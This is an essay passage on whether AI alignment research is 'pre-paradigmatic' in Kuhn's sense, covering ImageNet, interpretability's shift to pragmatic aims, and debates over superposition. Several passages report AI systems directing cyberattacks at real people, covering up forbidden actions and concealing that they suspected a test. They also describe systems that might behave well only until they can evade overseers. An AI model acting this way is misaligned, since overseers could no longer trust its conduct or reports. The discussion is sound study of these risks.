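The happiness dispute was easier to resolve than the one about consciousness because the two sides disagreed only about the shape of a curve. They accepted the same data and meant much the same thing by happiness, and neither had a general theory to defend. Both results could also be true, since one described part of the population and the other the whole. The reconciliation was incomplete, because Killingsworth and colleagues note that Deaton did not take part and that nobody should assume he agrees. Killingsworth also analysed the data himself,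 whereas the Cogitate project kept its theorists out of the analysis.

The collaboration also exposed an assumption both sides had made, that income affects happy and unhappy people in much the same way. Killingsworth and colleagues blame standard practices in social science for it. They noticed the assumption because the two studies had used different scales and reached different answers. If Kahneman and Deaton had used Killingsworth's scale, the studies would probably have agreed, and nobody would have had much reason to look at the unhappy minority separately. Rivals who agree on one method in advance, as the consciousness researchers did, avoid many disagreements that come from method, but they may also miss clues like this one.

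## AI safety research: a field said to have no paradigm yet

The two camps in the consciousness experiment disagreed about nearly everything, but they agreed on what each theory predicted and how to check it. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often cannot agree even on which results would show that an approach works, and many of them call their field "pre-paradigmatic".

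### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

Researchers who say alignment has no paradigm mean that it is still at the stage of competing schools, as the study of electricity was before Franklin. Kuhn thought that without a paradigm to establish which facts matter, researchers gather them more or less at random. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* illustrates the problem with an imaginary observer who sees a reading rise when a system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. Her measurements are sound, but she lacks the concept of entropy, which increases in both cases, so she decides that the reading must stand for several unrelated things.

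Alignment researchers also fall into schools. Some try to read a model's internal workings, some prove theorems about the kinds of agent that training tends to produce, and others use AI systems to help people check the work of stronger ones. They disagree most about how much today's systems can teach us about far more capable ones. Optimists think a method that works now will probably keep working. Pessimists think success now proves very little, because a system able to outwit its overseers might behave well only until it could get away with misbehaving. The same successful experiment might therefore lead an optimist to call the problem nearly solved and a pessimist to think it untouched. Franklin and his rivals also disagreed, but they could all produce the effects they were arguing about by rubbing a glass tube, while alignment researchers can't yet observe the far more capable systems.

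This difficulty was worse a few years ago, when researchers had little misbehaviour to study. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers can now test many ideas they once could only debate. But the pessimist worries about systems that can outwit their overseers, and evidence about weaker systems will reassure only someone who already shares the optimist's assumption.

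### Should researchers build a paradigm on purpose?

Some alignment researchers want to work on the field's foundations deliberately. They argue that in most sciences a framework whose predictions keep failing loses its supporters, even if nobody examines its assumptions. But rival approaches to alignment may differ only in what they predict about systems nobody can safely test, so ordinary research would not show which is right. A researcher can also make steady progress with a method without learning whether it is sound. For example, someone might prove that agents in one idealised environment tend to seek power, then prove the same for ten more, and never ask whether any of these environments resembles the real world. These alignment researchers would be satisfied if people who disagree about which approach is most promising could agree on what each would achieve if it succeeded, and they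 do not want everyone to follow one programme.

Others warn that a field that settles on a paradigm too early will build in assumptions nobody has examined. They argue that researchers first have to say what future AI systems will be like and what it means for them to behave well. A researcher may already be assuming, for example, that future systems will be larger versions of today's neural networks, or that a good system does whatever its user asks. They would have the field keep considering several answers to each question, and accept that dividing the problem into these two questions is itself a modest framework. Critics reply that most alignment researchers already avoid committing to one framework, and ask what anyone should do differently.

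A third group thinks Kuhn's account fits alignment poorly. He described sciences that try to discover how nature works, whereas alignment researchers want to build a safe AI system. Engineers can pursue different designs at the same time, as the makers of cars and locomotives do, because they rely on the same physics. According to this group, alignment researchers largely agree about the goal and are confused only about the means. Its members also point out that Kuhn's evidence came mainly from historical cases.

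Kuhn wrote in *Structure* that the most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. Scientists doing normal science can pass over such problems and choose ones they expect to solve. If alignment is as urgent as its researchers believe, they have less freedom to choose, and the field may never settle into normal science.

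But the third group overstates how much researchers agree about goals. Two researchers may both want a "safe" system but disagree about whether it should obey its user or follow its own judgement of what is right. The optimist and the pessimist also disagree about what counts as evidence, which is the kind of disagreement about standards that Kuhn described.

### Writing assumptions down and attacking them

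People who want to examine the field's foundations have proposed writing down the assumptions behind each approach, running competitions to find flaws in them, and holding conferences solely on foundations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, designed a sheet that authors can add to a machine-learning paper to explain how the work would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published long conversations between its pessimistic researchers and people who thought AI alignment was more tractable. The conversations made it clearer where the two sides differed, although newcomers had to dig through long threads to find the arguments. They did not end the dispute, and in 2022 the institute's Nate Soares was still arguing that most other researchers' plans avoid the hard part of the problem.

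Technical challenges to a single assumption have given clearer results. Stuart Armstrong examined whether an AI system could learn what people value by watching what they do. A man who eats cake may like cake and pursue it sensibly, or he may hate cake and be consistently bad at getting what he wants. Both accounts fit his behaviour equally well, so an observer cannot infer his values without assuming something about how well he plans. Armstrong exposed this assumption by building a rival explanation, much as the women who proposed the gathering account did in anthropology.

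*Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, describes efforts to work out how neural networks compute and lists eight articles under "Critiques". It estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on this full time, and it classes the work as an approach for the worst case. Readers can quickly compare the approach with its criticisms, but nobody seems to have measured whether such lists change anyone's plans. The method also has the same limit as a positionality statement, because researchers can write down only the assumptions they know they hold.

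### How much data is a fair test?

Most alignment researchers now study deep neural networks because deep learning came to dominate AI. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that the tests that helped deep learning become dominant were not neutral.

Some writers compare types of machine-learning model, such as neural networks and decision trees, to Kuhn's paradigms. Researchers commit to a type after it has a great success, which they take as a sign of more to come, and then work to extend it. If it fails, they may adjust its settings or say that it needs more data and computing power.

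Some types of model need much more data than others. Suppose model A labels 80% of images correctly after training on a thousand examples and 85% after a million, while model B scores 60% and then 95%. Which model is better depends on how much data they train on, and the same is true of computing power. Neural networks usually behave like model B.

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had to sort images into 1,000 categories. A network called AlexNet, the only deep-learning entry, got 16.4% of the images wrong, about ten percentage points better than the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning. But Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already won four computer-vision competitions with deep learning in the previous year and a half, with much less effect on the field.

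Dotan and Milli think that ImageNet had more influence than a better-established competition partly because of its size. Its 2010 collection held about 1.46 million images, while the other competition had fewer than 20,000. Sceptics had asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise one kind well. After 2012 many researchers took the value of huge datasets for granted. ImageNet therefore changed how they compared models as well as which model they preferred.

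Dotan and Milli see a limited form of incommensurability here. Supporters of different model types understand one another's words and see the same results, but they disagree about which conditions make a test fair. Those conditions also involve political values. Collecting huge datasets can compromise people's privacy, and expensive computing favours rich companies and uses a lot of energy.

Dotan and Milli's argument doesn't show that deep learning won unfairly, because a company with a million images wants to know which model does best with that many. Deep learning has also spread to kinds of reasoning that they listed among its weaknesses. But it did so with growing amounts of data and computing power, so its success doesn't show what other types of model would have achieved with the same investment. Alignment researchers who plan only for neural networks inherit the choice to invest in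 deep learning over those alternatives.

### A change in what counts as success

*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models, is the part of AI safety research that best fits Kuhn's account. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that interpretability inherited a paradigm from neuroscience, including the idea that networks represent things and the practice of disabling part of a network to see what changes.

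At first, showing that a network contained something intelligible was enough to count as a contribution. Then researchers found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. From about 2022, many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the mixed concepts into "features". This method produced its own anomalies. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, small collections missed some features, and larger ones split single features into pieces.

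Sharkey concluded that the field had entered a crisis, though he was developing a rival method and so had a reason to see one. He granted that the field may look pre-paradigmatic to someone who regards it as a branch of machine learning. Kuhn advised identifying the community before looking for its paradigm, but this does not help much when people disagree about which community it is.

Lindsey's update, dated 3 December 2026, describes a further change in the aims of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used to seek a full understanding of how neural networks work by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic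 Interpretability*, Nanda said that one of his influences was Anthropic's work on whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Safety researchers catch much misbehaviour by reading what models write, including their written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Researchers have also found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but they have made progress in translating a model's internal activity into text.

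*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put a model's internal state into words without knowing which components produced it. The researchers train one copy of the model to turn the numbers that represent the internal state into a description, and another copy to recover the numbers from that description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must carry information about the internal state.

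Lindsey does not explain the change in Kuhn's terms, and they fit only partly. The team has changed which problems it wants to solve and what it accepts as a solution, and Kuhn thought that such changes can make old questions disappear. "What is a feature?" may come to seem as pointless as the question of why metals are alike seemed to chemists after Lavoisier. But this looks more like a change of priorities than a revolution, because the team has not replaced its theory of neural networks with an incompatible one, and it changed partly because somebody had to investigate incidents.

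The two standards may still conflict. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers compare interpretability with methods that use fewer resources and look only at a model's outputs, they will keep whatever scores well, even if it explains nothing. The new standard also favours the optimist in the older dispute, because it rewards methods that work on current models.

### An insider doubts the evidence

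Shortly before Lindsey's update, Cammarata, who had helped introduce superposition to the field, rejected the evidence for it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits a circuit, or group of connected neurons, that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car detector in an image-recognition network seemed to pass its signal to neurons for dogs, and they thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neurons recover it. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of none in print.

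He also retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks that run short of neurons pack unrelated things together, the small ones should have done so. He found instead that their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

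Cammarata's test, varying the size of the network, was much like varying the proportion of nitric oxide, and he had helped to establish the assumption he was testing. But he calls his conclusion a working hypothesis, and it depends on what counts as one meaning. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better models and tools may explain part of the difference, but he also lets a neuron have small related uses and still count as having one main job, and he warns that the 90% figure changes with the threshold.

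Other researchers have reached similar results. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that people can describe neurons concisely, but Cammarata is a co-author. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide a more independent check from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Earlier work had mostly looked at what makes a neuron fire, but they looked at what it adds to a model's output and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire studies but notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques work on companies' unpublished designs.

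If Cammarata is right, the field gave up interpreting neurons because it misread a few examples, and Anthropic's team turned away from full understanding just as the task was getting easier. Researchers who study the same networks but disagree this much about where to start resemble Kuhn's competing schools.

### Could an AI system see past the framework?

AI models now do some AI safety research, and they learn about a field largely from what its members have written. They learn from the same solved problems that, in Kuhn's account, give students their paradigm, and the standard view probably appears in their training data far more often than any objection to it.

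The history of neuron research supports this worry. In 2023, a project at OpenAI used a language model to describe neurons, and its low score seemed to confirm that neurons made little sense. The researchers had asked the model to describe what made each neuron fire, and Shone and Dunlap give an example of what such descriptions can miss. One neuron adds the name "John" when a model is asked about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A typical automated description does not mention John. Cammarata reports that another tool, which looked only at the preceding words, found unrelated jobs in a neuron for the *Titanic*. The neuron was often predicting that the next word was "boat". A more capable model with the same instructions might have made the same mistakes. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, changing the instructions given to AI analysts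 changed their conclusions.

There is also evidence that AI tools can find what people miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported the finding. AI agents with the new tool were also better than agents without it at finding out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. But people already had the idea that a model might suspect a test, so the tool found new examples of a known category. The model that writes the descriptions also starts as a copy of the model it describes, and nothing in its training directly rewards it for being faithful. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the describing model may invent the thoughts that researchers are looking for.

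A better argument for AI systems is that they make unusual measurements easy. Cammarata wants agents to run large numbers of experiments on neurons, and Tigges and colleagues already use agents to write and test descriptions, although people still decided what to doubt in the neuron studies. An agent that varied every proportion in Priestley's test could have exposed his assumption if somebody had noticed the odd result.

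AI systems also read more widely than any specialist. Sharkey points out that neuroscientists knew, perhaps as early as 1998, about cells that respond to several unrelated things, long before the same discovery unsettled interpretability researchers. A model that has read both literatures could connect them sooner. Sharkey doubts that an earlier connection would have saved the field a huge amount of time, and wide reading would help only where another field already has the missing idea. If most laboratories consult the same few models, they may lose some of the disagreement that Longino's kind of criticism depends on.

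None of these examples tests whether a model can question an assumption that all its sources share. To test this, researchers could train a model only on chemistry written before Lavoisier and then give it Priestley's measurements. A model trained on modern books would be unsuitable because those books already explain oxygen.
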